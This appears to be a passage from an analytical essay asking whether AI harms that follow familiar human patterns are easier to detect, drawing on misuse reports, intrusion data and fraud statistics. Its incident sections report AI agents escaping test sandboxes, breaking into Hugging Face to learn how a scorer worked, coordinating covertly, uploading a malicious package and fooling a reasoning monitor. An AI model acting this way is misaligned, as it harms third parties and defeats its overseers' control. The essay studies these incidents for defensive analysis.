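An example with invented numbers makes the advantage in detection easier to judge. Suppose a company's AI systems perform ten million acts a day, 100 of them harmful. If the harm follows a known pattern, the company can use a detector built for that pattern, which catches 99% of the harmful acts and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. If the harm follows no known pattern, the company has to flag anything unusual. Suppose this catches 50% of the harmful acts and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones.

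For the known pattern, the share of alarms that are real is

(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. The table compares the two detectors over one day. The last row assumes that an employee needs ten minutes to check each alarm.

| | Detector for a known pattern | Detector for anything unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts caught | 99 | 50 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |
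| Share of alarms that are real | about 1% | about 0.05% |
| Staff time per harmful act caught | 17 hours | 333 hours |

An alarm about the known pattern is about twenty times more likely to be real. This is a large advantage, but harmful acts are so rare that, even with a very good detector, 99 of every 100 alarms are still false. If the company blocked every act that set off an alarm, it would stop about 10,000 harmless acts a day along with 99 harmful ones.

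The company can do better by judging users on several acts. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is malicious, and the company investigates only users who set off the alarm on two separate acts. With the known-pattern detector, 98% of malicious users and one in a million honest users do so, which means about 91% of the investigated users are malicious. With the detector for unusual behaviour, the figure is only about 2.4%. But these figures assume that false alarms occur at random among honest users. A security researcher whose work sets off the alarm once will probably set it off again the next day.

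The 99% catch rate also lasts only as long as offenders keep to the pattern. If they change their methods enough that the detector catches just 10 of the 100 harmful acts, it will still raise about 10,000 false alarms. If the other detector still caught 50, it would now stop five times as many harmful acts but raise ten times as many false alarms, so a sensible company would want both detectors.

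### Old methods, made faster

So far, people have mostly misused AI for things that people already did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 abusive networks since February 2024. In the cases involving computer intrusion, OpenAI found no evidence of new tactics, or that its models had given attackers new offensive abilities. In a short summary of the findings, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote that offenders "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

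One set of Chinese-language accounts, for instance, used ChatGPT to write polite, formal phishing emails from invented academics and conference organisers, meant to trick recipients into giving an attacker access. The language was better than it might have been without ChatGPT, but some of the signatures still had implausible contact details.

OpenAI's reports from 2026 mostly continue the pattern. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) divides a typical scam into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs up emotion and a "sting" that takes the money. It notes that swindlers used letters and telegrams in the nineteenth century. In one case, a gang probably based in Cambodia advertised a fake dating agency to young Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted them, and people using ChatGPT later took over the conversation. In August, TechRadar's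 *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* described another Cambodian operation involving romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described the closest thing to a new method. The operators posed as Chinese immigrants living in the United States and wrote to a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer to talk about American policy failures. OpenAI said that this "appeared to be a novel tactic". But writing fake fan mail is only slightly different from writing fake comments, and most of the operation's posts attracted little or no attention.

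Two Russian fake institutes used the same old method with very different results. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a sham think tank that claimed to be based in Israel, with copied academic work on its website and a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. It seems to have reached few people. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described another Russian group with a front in Latin America, as well as Iranian operators who invented journalists. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Iranians placed almost 100 articles under false names. OpenAI rated this second Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The June campaigns were Category 1, meaning they stayed on one platform and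 showed no sign of spreading further.

The October operations used a familiar method, since front organisations are much older than AI. The operations were unusually successful, but AI may not be the reason. According to Bot Mutiny, the Russian group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see the group producing campaign material.

AI companies collect this evidence partly by looking for patterns of misuse they already know, so a new method is less likely to appear in their reports. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over one year for misuse related to computer attacks. All 13,873 malicious actions they recorded fitted MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. But they had chosen those accounts because they knew enough about them to match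 their actions to the catalogue.

Besides, people chose most of the tactics in these reports. The reports are good evidence that criminals and governments have used AI for familiar purposes, but weaker evidence about what a model would do if it pursued its own goal. The blackmail and vending-machine experiments are more relevant to that question.

### Crimes made of innocent requests

OpenAI's cases also show that knowing what kind of harm to expect is not enough to catch it. ChatGPT refused when Russian-speaking criminals asked it directly for malicious software. They then asked for parts that had legitimate uses, such as code that monitors a computer's clipboard, and probably put the parts together elsewhere. OpenAI understands this kind of software well, but it could not tell from one such request that a crime was under way.

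OpenAI calls this the "gray zone" and says that a meaningful share of harmful activity falls into it. Scammers translate text, fix code and build websites, but so do millions of other people. The company therefore looks for patterns in users' behavior, much like the hypothetical company that waits for a second alarm. This works less well when offenders split up their work. In another case, a group of Korean-language accounts each concentrated on one narrow task, which would make any single account look more innocent, whether or not the users intended that. Some offenders also used several companies' models, so no one company could see the whole operation.

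Offenders also learn what detectors look for. Public discussion had taught many readers to treat the long dash as a sign of AI writing. One scam network learned this from the same discussion and asked ChatGPT to leave the dash out.

If an imitation-trained model uses harmful tactics, it has a further advantage because it has learned how honest people write emails, run businesses and explain their decisions. Its harmful acts may look so much like ordinary ones that we never notice them. A strange act, like AlphaGo's move 37, is easier to notice, though the main difficulty may then be understanding it.

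### Defences sized to human limits

Many defences work because of limits on what people can do. Most people's private email, for instance, has never needed much protection from blackmailers, because reading it takes too long. Suppose 1 mailbox in 200 contains a secret worth $5,000 to a blackmailer, and a person needs 20 hours to read a mailbox. Finding one secret takes an average of 4,000 hours, so the blackmailer earns $1.25 an hour. Now suppose a model can read a mailbox for $2. Each secret then costs $400 to find, and blackmailing strangers becomes lucrative. The method and the law against it are the same, but the main defence was the time a person needed to read the email, and the model removes it.

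Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) similarly reports that, in computer networks, unusual systems used to be safer because intruders needed time to understand them, but AI has made them easy to understand. It also reports that an activist, several criminals and a state spy each targeted many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. These were the most notable cases Anthropic found, not typical ones.

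How quickly attackers can adapt also matters. When security companies learned to recognise a piece of malicious software, its makers used to have to spend time and money building a new version. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that gave this job to AI agents, which checked whether security products had detected the group's software and kept rewriting it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic concludes that attackers can now, at least in theory, get around new detection methods faster than defenders can produce them.

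People who plan something large have also usually needed accomplices, any of whom may talk. If each of 300 employees has a 1% chance of exposing an operation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If AI does most of the work and only five employees remain, the chance falls to about 5%. OpenAI's February report describes a Chinese influence operation that seems to have employed at least hundreds of people. OpenAI learned about it because one person linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit the operation's status reports.

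*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, names these changes. AI can *expand* existing threats by making attacks cheaper, so that more people can attack more targets. It can introduce *new* threats that people could not practically carry out themselves. It can also *alter* the usual character of threats, for example by making attacks more precisely targeted or harder to trace.

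The cheap blackmail is an expanded threat, but an altered threat may be harder to recognise in a list of familiar techniques. Guru and colleagues discuss a 2025 spying campaign in which an AI agent carried out many stages of each attack by itself and decided what to do next. The campaign used 30 catalogued techniques. Dozens of attackers whom they rated as medium risk used at least that many, yet the campaign received the highest possible risk score. It was dangerous because the agent linked the techniques together with little human help, which the catalogue had no entry for.

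The comparative safety claim is mainly a reason to fear new threats more than old ones. A model that kept strictly to human-typical strategies might introduce few new methods and still expand or alter many existing threats. We could still anticipate the methods, but perhaps not how often we would encounter them. Detection would suffer more, because offenders could quickly change whatever gave them away. Defences that depended on people being slow, expensive or disloyal might stop working altogether.

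AI removes some of the defenders' limits too. If a model could check an alarm for ten cents, the company in the earlier example could check a day's 100,000 alarms about unusual behaviour for about $10,000, instead of paying for more than 16,000 hours of work. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to commit them. This shows that many potential victims already use the same tools as swindlers, though it doesn't measure money lost or saved.

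However, attackers may adopt the tools faster than defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, because organisations have to build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators. They point out that an attacker can skip these steps. A criminal can try a new model on the day it is released, while a hospital may still lack the money to replace its old computers.

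## Computer intrusion, where familiar and novel attacks can be compared

Computer security comes close to counting separately the attack methods that victims could have known about and the ones they couldn't. Nobody does this for most crimes. A *vulnerability* is a mistake in software that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent, such as run commands on someone else's machine. When a vulnerability becomes public, it usually gets a dated entry in a shared catalogue called CVE, and the software's maker releases a corrective patch. An attack that uses the flaw before defenders know about it is called a *zero-day* attack, because they have had zero days to prepare.

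Researchers can use the dates to follow the same flaw in the same software before and after it became public. No other field comes as close to meeting the "other things being equal" condition in the comparative safety claim. Roughly, a zero-day attack is a novel harm, and an attack through a published flaw is a familiar one.

### Before and after a flaw is published

The best evidence for the claim comes from Bilge and Dumitras's *Before We Knew It* (2012). They had records of programs downloaded to 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security products. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched the old records for those files. If a file had reached a computer before the flaw it exploited became public, they had found a zero-day attack.

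"Before We Knew It" identified 18 flaws from 2008 to 2011 that attackers exploited before the flaws became public. Nobody had previously known that 11 of them had been used in these zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before the flaw became public, with a median of eight months and a mean of 312 days. These figures may be too low, because the method misses any flaw that never became public.

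The world has changed since then, and newer figures measure somewhat different things. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. In one case, extortionists were breaking into Oracle's business software by 9 August, weeks before a patch existed, and there were suspicious signs a month earlier. Executives at many of the affected organizations received emails about the theft in late September. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, an annual report from Google's incident investigators, puts the median time that intruders go unnoticed at 14 days, or 122 days for espionage. The 14-day median covers break-ins of every kind and doesn't measure how long the flaws themselves stayed secret.

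Once a flaw is public, defenders can patch it, and security companies can update their products to recognise attacks that use it. The comparative safety claim predicts this advantage. But publication also informs attackers, and a patch can reveal exactly what was wrong. Bilge and Dumitras found that after publication, the number of attacks through a flaw rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. A flaw in software from the German company SAP followed a milder version of this pattern in 2025. According to Mandiant, at least four groups had probably used it before the patch came out in April, and Google's analysts then saw six more groups start using it.

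Whether publication reduces the number of successful break-ins depends on both changes. If attacks become k times as common and patches stop a fraction f of them, the number of successes changes by a factor of

k(1 − f)

assuming that every attack worked beforehand. Suppose patches stop 90% of attacks. If attacks have only doubled, the number of break-ins falls to a fifth of what it was. If attacks have increased 100,000-fold, there are 10,000 times as many break-ins as before. The break-even point is a tenfold increase. Each attack is ten times less likely to succeed in all three cases, so the comparative claim is true of each attack even when total harm rises.

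Victims also differ in how much they can lose. Most of the zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found hit few computers, which suggests that the attackers chose their targets carefully. Stuxnet, a worm that attacked industrial control systems, combined four zero-days, and such an attack may do more damage than thousands of infections on home computers. Total harm would fall even if publication led to 100 times as many break-ins, provided the average loss from each dropped by more than 99%. Bilge and Dumitras counted attacks, not losses, so we can't tell from their figures whether attacks did more damage before or after publication.

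### How break-ins begin

The American telecoms company Verizon analyses data breaches every year, and its 2026 report covers more than 22,000 between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of these breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. For the first time in the report's 19 years, stolen credentials, such as passwords, were not the most common way in, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

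Some of the 31% may have been novel attacks. Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a law firm's summary for executives, describes them as attacks through known flaws, but a flaw that was known when somebody compiled the statistics may have been unknown when the attacker used it. Mandiant's "exploit" category includes attacks on any flaw with a CVE entry, whether they came before or after the entry. The flaws that Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 were zero-days in widely used business software, including the SAP and Oracle flaws.

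Mandiant's full breakdown is more useful because it puts an upper limit on the share of intrusions that zero-days could account for. It covers the 2025 investigations in which Mandiant could tell how the intruder got in.

| How the intruder got in | Share of investigations |
|---|---|
| Software flaw, published or not | 32% |
| Deceiving someone by phone | 11% |
| Access gained earlier by another intruder | 10% |
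| Stolen credentials | 9% |
| Malicious or hijacked websites | 8% |
| Deceptive email | 6% |
| Insiders | 6% |
| Access through another organisation | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

Even if every attack in the first row had used a zero-day, 68% of the intrusions would have begun some other way. Deception by phone or email, stolen credentials and insiders together account for 32%, the same share as software flaws, zero-day or not. The figures may undercount novel attacks, because investigators are probably less likely to work out how an intruder got in if the method was new to them. But old methods still account for a large part of the damage that organisations call Mandiant in to investigate.

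The table also gives some support to the view that defenders learn, since deceptive email was behind 22% of intrusions in 2022 and only 6% in 2025. However, deception by phone has become more common, and Mandiant says that live conversation is much harder for automatic defences to stop than email. In one long campaign, criminals rang companies' help desks, pretended to be employees and asked for password resets.

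Organisations are also slow to apply the fixes they have. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and the organisations Verizon surveyed had fully fixed only 26% of them, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, reports that the typical time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, while the median organisation had about 50% more critical flaws to fix. Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploited flaws more on slow patching than on attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

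Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives Mandiant's estimate that attackers start using a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch is released. An organisation that then took 43 days to install the patch would be exposed for 50 days, and for 43 of them the flaw would be public and the patch available. The seven-day and 43-day figures come from different datasets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that attackers gain some time from a flaw's novelty and much more from slow patching.

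An AI model that used only published attacks would benefit from organisations being slow to install patches. It would also make these delays more dangerous if it could try every published flaw against every organisation that had not yet patched it.

### A spying campaign with public tools

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the campaign mentioned earlier, in which spies used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to carry out many stages of each attack autonomously. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) presents the campaign as the first known case of its kind.

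The methods seem to have been mostly familiar. A commentary by the security blog mbgsec (2025) concluded that AI had made the attackers much better at coordinating open-source tools, writing code to exploit flaws, moving between machines and analysing stolen data. It also called their activity very noisy, meaning it left many signs a defender could notice. Open-source tools and noisy activity should both make an intruder easier to catch.

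But Anthropic, which disclosed the campaign, can see how customers use its model. If spies ran a model on their own computers, no one would have that view. The commentator wondered why Chinese attackers had not used one of the many Chinese models, and complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that would let others investigate. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on Anthropic's account to judge how new the attacks were.

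### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws by running them as agents in closed environments that were supposed to have no internet access. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published detailed accounts, so we can examine whether each step used a known method.

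The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied them with software packages. They then found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. They used these to upload a malicious dataset, which caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal private information and later to run the agents' commands. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of a server to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They also copied four private collections of code. About a week later, in a separate attack on OpenAI's research computers, agents downloaded a published method for exploiting a recent flaw and adapted it to the machine they were on.

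The agents used new flaws, a published flaw and exposed credentials. Security companies mostly emphasised the older techniques. Elastic, which sells detection software, called the path through Hugging Face "familiar" and said that its existing rules covered such behaviour. McKerchar argued in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that security principles three decades old still determined the outcome. OpenAI itself wrote that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", although it also called their abilities a critical shift.

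The mixture supports the comparative safety claim in one respect. An intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw still has to find credentials, gain privileges and move between machines, and a defender may recognise any of those steps. If there are four familiar steps and the defender has an independent 50% chance of noticing each, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. The agents lost their access on 13 July, two days after they first ran commands there, whereas zero-day attacks in Bilge and Dumitras's data typically lasted months.

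OpenAI also had warnings but did less in response. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to agents in the same kind of test and decided that they did not need to stop it. After the agents overloaded the package program in early July, staff found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the program offline, blocked the paths the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day or soon after, agents began using another unknown flaw in the same program. The staff could recognise an intrusion, but they had not expected their own test to turn into a real attack.

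The organisation of the attack was much less familiar than its techniques. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents assigned work to others, and some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the group.

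Human criminals also divide up work and share tools, but they rarely assemble 700 accomplices in a few days. In a group that large, somebody would probably talk, as in the earlier example of 300 employees. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only after a monitoring alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

The agents' motive was also unusual for intruders. Many of them had impossible tasks and looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR, which investigates AI systems independently, concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Cheating on a test is familiar human behavior, but a security team considering who might attack Hugging Face would have thought of thieves and spies well before AI agents trying to cheat on another company's test.

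We also cannot attribute all of this conduct to imitation. OpenAI found that its reinforcement learning had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for using off-limits systems, and that such behaviour became more common as training went on. The agents may have learned the techniques from human writing and the habit of using them from rewards. METR's findings are also limited because its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

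### Weak passwords and a false package

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. In each case, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret text. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a mistake in the set-up.

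The methods in the first three cases were old. Anthropic said the models used "basic techniques", such as exploiting weak passwords, and didn't find or exploit any complex flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets until it found one it could enter with well-known techniques.

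The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its July report hadn't noticed these attacks, which should have been among the easiest to detect if familiarity makes detection easy. The earliest of the three cases dated from April, and Anthropic did not notify anyone until 27 July. Knowing about weak passwords doesn't help an organisation that has one and isn't monitoring its use.

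Defences worked better against Claude Mythos 5. In its test, the model found instructions for employees to install a software package that didn't exist, so it created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library from which programmers get most Python software. PyPI's automatic systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real computers had installed and run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malicious code, and the model used credentials from that computer to enter the company's database.

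In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that defence in a longer assessment, which found that the models had shown *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm in order to finish a task. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack with stronger hints that the internet was real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

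Anthropic had seen milder versions of both faults before, and did not regard them as "categorically new failure modes". People behave in similar ways. An employee who badly wants to finish a job may decide that a warning doesn't apply, and the human writing used to train models contains many such excuses. Even so, Anthropic admits that its tests before release did not predict misconduct this serious, partly because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

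The familiar style of reasoning helped to hide the problem. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that checks a model's reasoning for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. This is a problem for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's hope that an overseer could read an agent's plans and block the dangerous ones. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

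Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, which spanned seven runs, and no others as serious. The investigators knew what they were looking for and still had to sort through an enormous number of harmless cases, as in the earlier example of a hundred harmful acts in ten million.

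Newer models did better in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 test, but still not well. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after stating that they were in a simulation. They were right this time, so we can't be sure what they would do on the real internet.

### New flaws of old types

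The flaw that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet was a zero-day, so it counts as novel by the standard used so far. Most zero-days, though, are new instances of long-familiar kinds of mistakes. Charrier and colleagues reviewed the 90 zero-days of 2025 and saw "known, yet prolific, problems". About 35% were mistakes in how a program handles its memory, and others came from programs that failed to check what users sent them or what users had permission to do.

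So an attack can be a new instance of a familiar type. Some defences work only against a single instance. Nobody can write a patch for a flaw until somebody has found it, and a detector that looks for one malicious file won't recognise the next. Other defences, such as giving each program only the access it needs, work against the whole type or limit the damage whatever the flaw is. Web browsers may be an example of success. They accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, a much smaller share than in 2021 and 2022, and Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that efforts to make browsers safer are working. They add that attackers have also become better at hiding, which could explain part of the fall.

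The comparative safety claim is harder to apply to a model because searching for zero-days, or flaws unknown to defenders, is itself a human-typical strategy. People have searched software for such flaws for decades, some to fix them and others to sell or use them. A model could therefore imitate people perfectly and still attack through a flaw that no defender had heard of. Defenders could use its resemblance to people to predict the types of flaw it might exploit, but not to identify which program to patch.

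Models now find such flaws in large numbers. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that, after the July incident, the release notes for the package program the agents had attacked credited OpenAI with finding eight separate flaws. AI tools are also increasing the speed and volume of discovery, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*.

Attackers could use zero-days more widely if new flaws became cheap to find. In 2012, Bilge and Dumitras put the price of a new flaw at between $5,000 and $250,000. A buyer at that price has reason to save the flaw for valuable targets, since each use makes it more likely to be detected. That probably helps explain why most of the zero-day attacks they found hit so few computers. An attacker whose model can find a replacement in days, as OpenAI's agents did, has much less reason to hold back. Zero-day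 attacks could then keep the high success rate of novel attacks while reaching the large number of victims that used to be hit only after a flaw was made public.

Defenders can run the same searches on their own software before attackers do. Since the incident, OpenAI has used its models to look for flaws in its critical infrastructure, and Charrier and colleagues expect AI agents to help companies fix flaws before attackers find them. But somebody has to check each report, write a patch and make sure it doesn't break anything else. If models find 100 serious flaws a month and a team can fix 70, the team will have 360 unfixed flaws after a year. CIS reports that such backlogs have already forced the closure of some programmes that pay people to report flaws, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

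A patch also protects only the people who install it. OpenAI reported the flaws in the package program to its maker, JFrog, and helped check the fixes. Every other organisation that ran its own copy then had to update it, and attackers could learn from the release notes where to look for the flaws.

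## Fraud and manipulation, long known and still effective

The methods of fraud and manipulation are among the best known, so they are a good test of how much knowing a method helps people defend against it. Swindlers exploit weaknesses such as trust in a familiar name. Nobody can remove that trust the way a software maker fixes a reported flaw, because people also need it for honest business.

### How a fraud works

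In March 2025, an elderly person in Missouri was about to buy a property when an email arrived with instructions for wiring more than $1.3 million. The email seemed to come from the title company, which handles the paperwork and payment in many American house sales, but the instructions were for an account chosen by a criminal. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes the case.

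Most frauds share the features of this one. The criminal exploited the buyer's existing trust in the title company. The story was plausible, because a buyer at that stage expects to receive payment instructions. The payment was somewhat urgent, since paying late can delay or sink a purchase. And a bank transfer is hard to reverse once the money has moved on. In this case the bank froze the account in time. Its owner was another victim, whom criminals had told to send $1 million to Hong Kong.

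Other frauds build trust slowly. *Romance-baiting* scams combine a long online relationship with a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) divides them into a "hook", a "line" and a "sinker". The victim sees invented profits on a fake trading site and puts in more money. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear. Some victims later receive an offer to recover the money, which is another scam.

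Honest persuasion also tries to change what people believe or do, but it gives them reasons that the speaker thinks are true and relevant, and leaves them free to check. Manipulation gets around a person's judgement through falsehoods, true statements chosen to mislead, or pressure that leaves no time to think. A rough test is whether the attempt would still work if the target knew what the speaker was doing. If a fundraiser admitted to describing a sick child in order to win a donation, many people would still give. A swindler who admitted to setting a deadline of tonight only to stop the victim from phoning the bank would be unlikely to succeed.

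### What old frauds still cost

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Fraud accounted for about 85% of the losses. The table shows how losses from some long-established types of fraud have changed.

| Type of fraud | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake investments | $4.57 billion | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
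| Romance and false friendship | $0.65 billion | $0.67 billion | $0.93 billion |
| Posing as a government official | $0.39 billion | $0.41 billion | $0.80 billion |

Losses from business email compromise, which includes the fake supplier emails described earlier, have barely changed in three years, at about $3 billion a year. Better precautions may be offsetting a rise in attempts, or the companies willing to take precautions may have taken them long ago. The totals aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, but they show that a well-known trick can keep causing large losses.

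Investment fraud nearly doubled over the same period. In 2025, $7.2 billion of the losses came from fake cryptocurrency investments. Promising people high returns is an old trick, but cryptocurrency gave swindlers a quick way to move money across borders without a bank that could reverse the transfer. An old fraud can therefore grow quickly when one part of it improves.

These figures cover only what victims reported. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that an unknown number of victims never report. Some of the increase could also come from victims becoming more willing to report.

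Many victims can't report a fraud because they don't know it is happening. In Operation Level Up, federal agents look for people who are sending money to fake cryptocurrency investments, and warn them. They reached 3,780 victims in 2025. Although this kind of scam is highly predictable, 78% of those victims did not know they were being cheated. One victim was about to sell a house to invest $500,000. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved these victims about $226 million, or roughly $60,000 each on average.

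Employers do little better with fraud by their own staff. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about cases they have investigated, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The typical fraud went on for 12 months before anyone discovered it, and the median loss was $104,000. The typical duration fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition to 12 by 2022, so employers did get better at catching fraud for a while, but it hasn't fallen since. The true duration may be longer, because the study can't include undiscovered frauds.

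Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits (15%). Managers' routine reviews found 13%. Slightly more cases were discovered by accident (4%) than by automated monitoring of transactions (3%).

Dishonest employees are also hard to identify in advance. Employers had run background checks on 64% of the perpetrators before hiring them, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying. ACFE reports that 84% of perpetrators had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, but the investigators recorded these signs after they knew who was guilty. Many honest employees would probably show such signs too.

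### Telling lies from truth

Fraud often works partly because people are bad at telling when someone is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments in which 24,483 people judged on the spot, without special training or aids, whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because people tend to believe what others tell them.

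Outside the laboratory, this small advantage nearly disappears. Suppose 1 statement in 100 is a lie. A judge with these abilities would call 47% of the lies and 39% of the truths lies. The share of accusations that were correct would be

(0.01 × 0.47) / (0.01 × 0.47 + 0.99 × 0.39) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2%. Accusing people at random would be right 1% of the time.

In a later analysis, Bond and DePaulo found little sign that some people are much better than others at detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best individual scores, about 75%, were no higher than lucky guessing would produce among so many people. Experienced judges did no better than beginners.

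Later researchers have argued more about the cause of this failure than about the 54%. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested whether people fail because they rely on the wrong signs or because liars give off few signs. It concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong signs, and that the main problem is how weak the signs are. This is a little surprising, because people everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous (Levine, 2018), but they may not use those beliefs when they judge whether someone is lying. If reliable signs hardly exist, teaching people to look for them won't help much.

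Bond and DePaulo were less gloomy about their result than many who cite it. They called the ability to tell lies from truths "nontrivial" because the effect was larger than about 60% of those measured in similar reviews in social psychology. The experiments also tested only snap judgements, made without outside evidence. An accountant can check a colleague's story against a bank statement instead of relying on the colleague's demeanour.

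### Defences that don't depend on spotting the lie

Some defences work even if everybody believes the swindler. A bank can cap losses by limiting how much a customer may send to a new account in one day. A company can separate duties, so that the employee who approves a new supplier can't also pay it. Both rules require only knowledge of how fraud usually works, and they apply to every payment, so nobody has to suspect a particular one.

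Separating duties among employees fails if they conspire. In the cases ACFE collected, the median loss was $55,000 when one person committed the fraud and $324,000 when three or more did. People with enough authority can also ignore the rules. Investigators blamed 19% of the frauds mainly on somebody overriding existing controls, and 33% on a lack of controls.

Companies that hand this work to AI may get less from separating duties than they expect. If two employees each have a 5% chance of approving a given false invoice and decide independently, both approve it only 0.25% of the time. If two copies of one model each have the same 5% chance but always make the same decision, both approve it 5% of the time, so the second check adds nothing.

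The table compares the median loss and duration of frauds in organisations with and without some common controls.

| Control | Loss with it | Loss without it | Duration with it | Duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
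| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Hotline for tips | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 17 months |

Because these are comparisons, not experiments, they may overstate the controls' effect. An organisation that carries out surprise audits is probably careful in other ways. A control that uncovers small frauds that would otherwise go unnoticed also lowers the median loss, even if it never prevents a large fraud.

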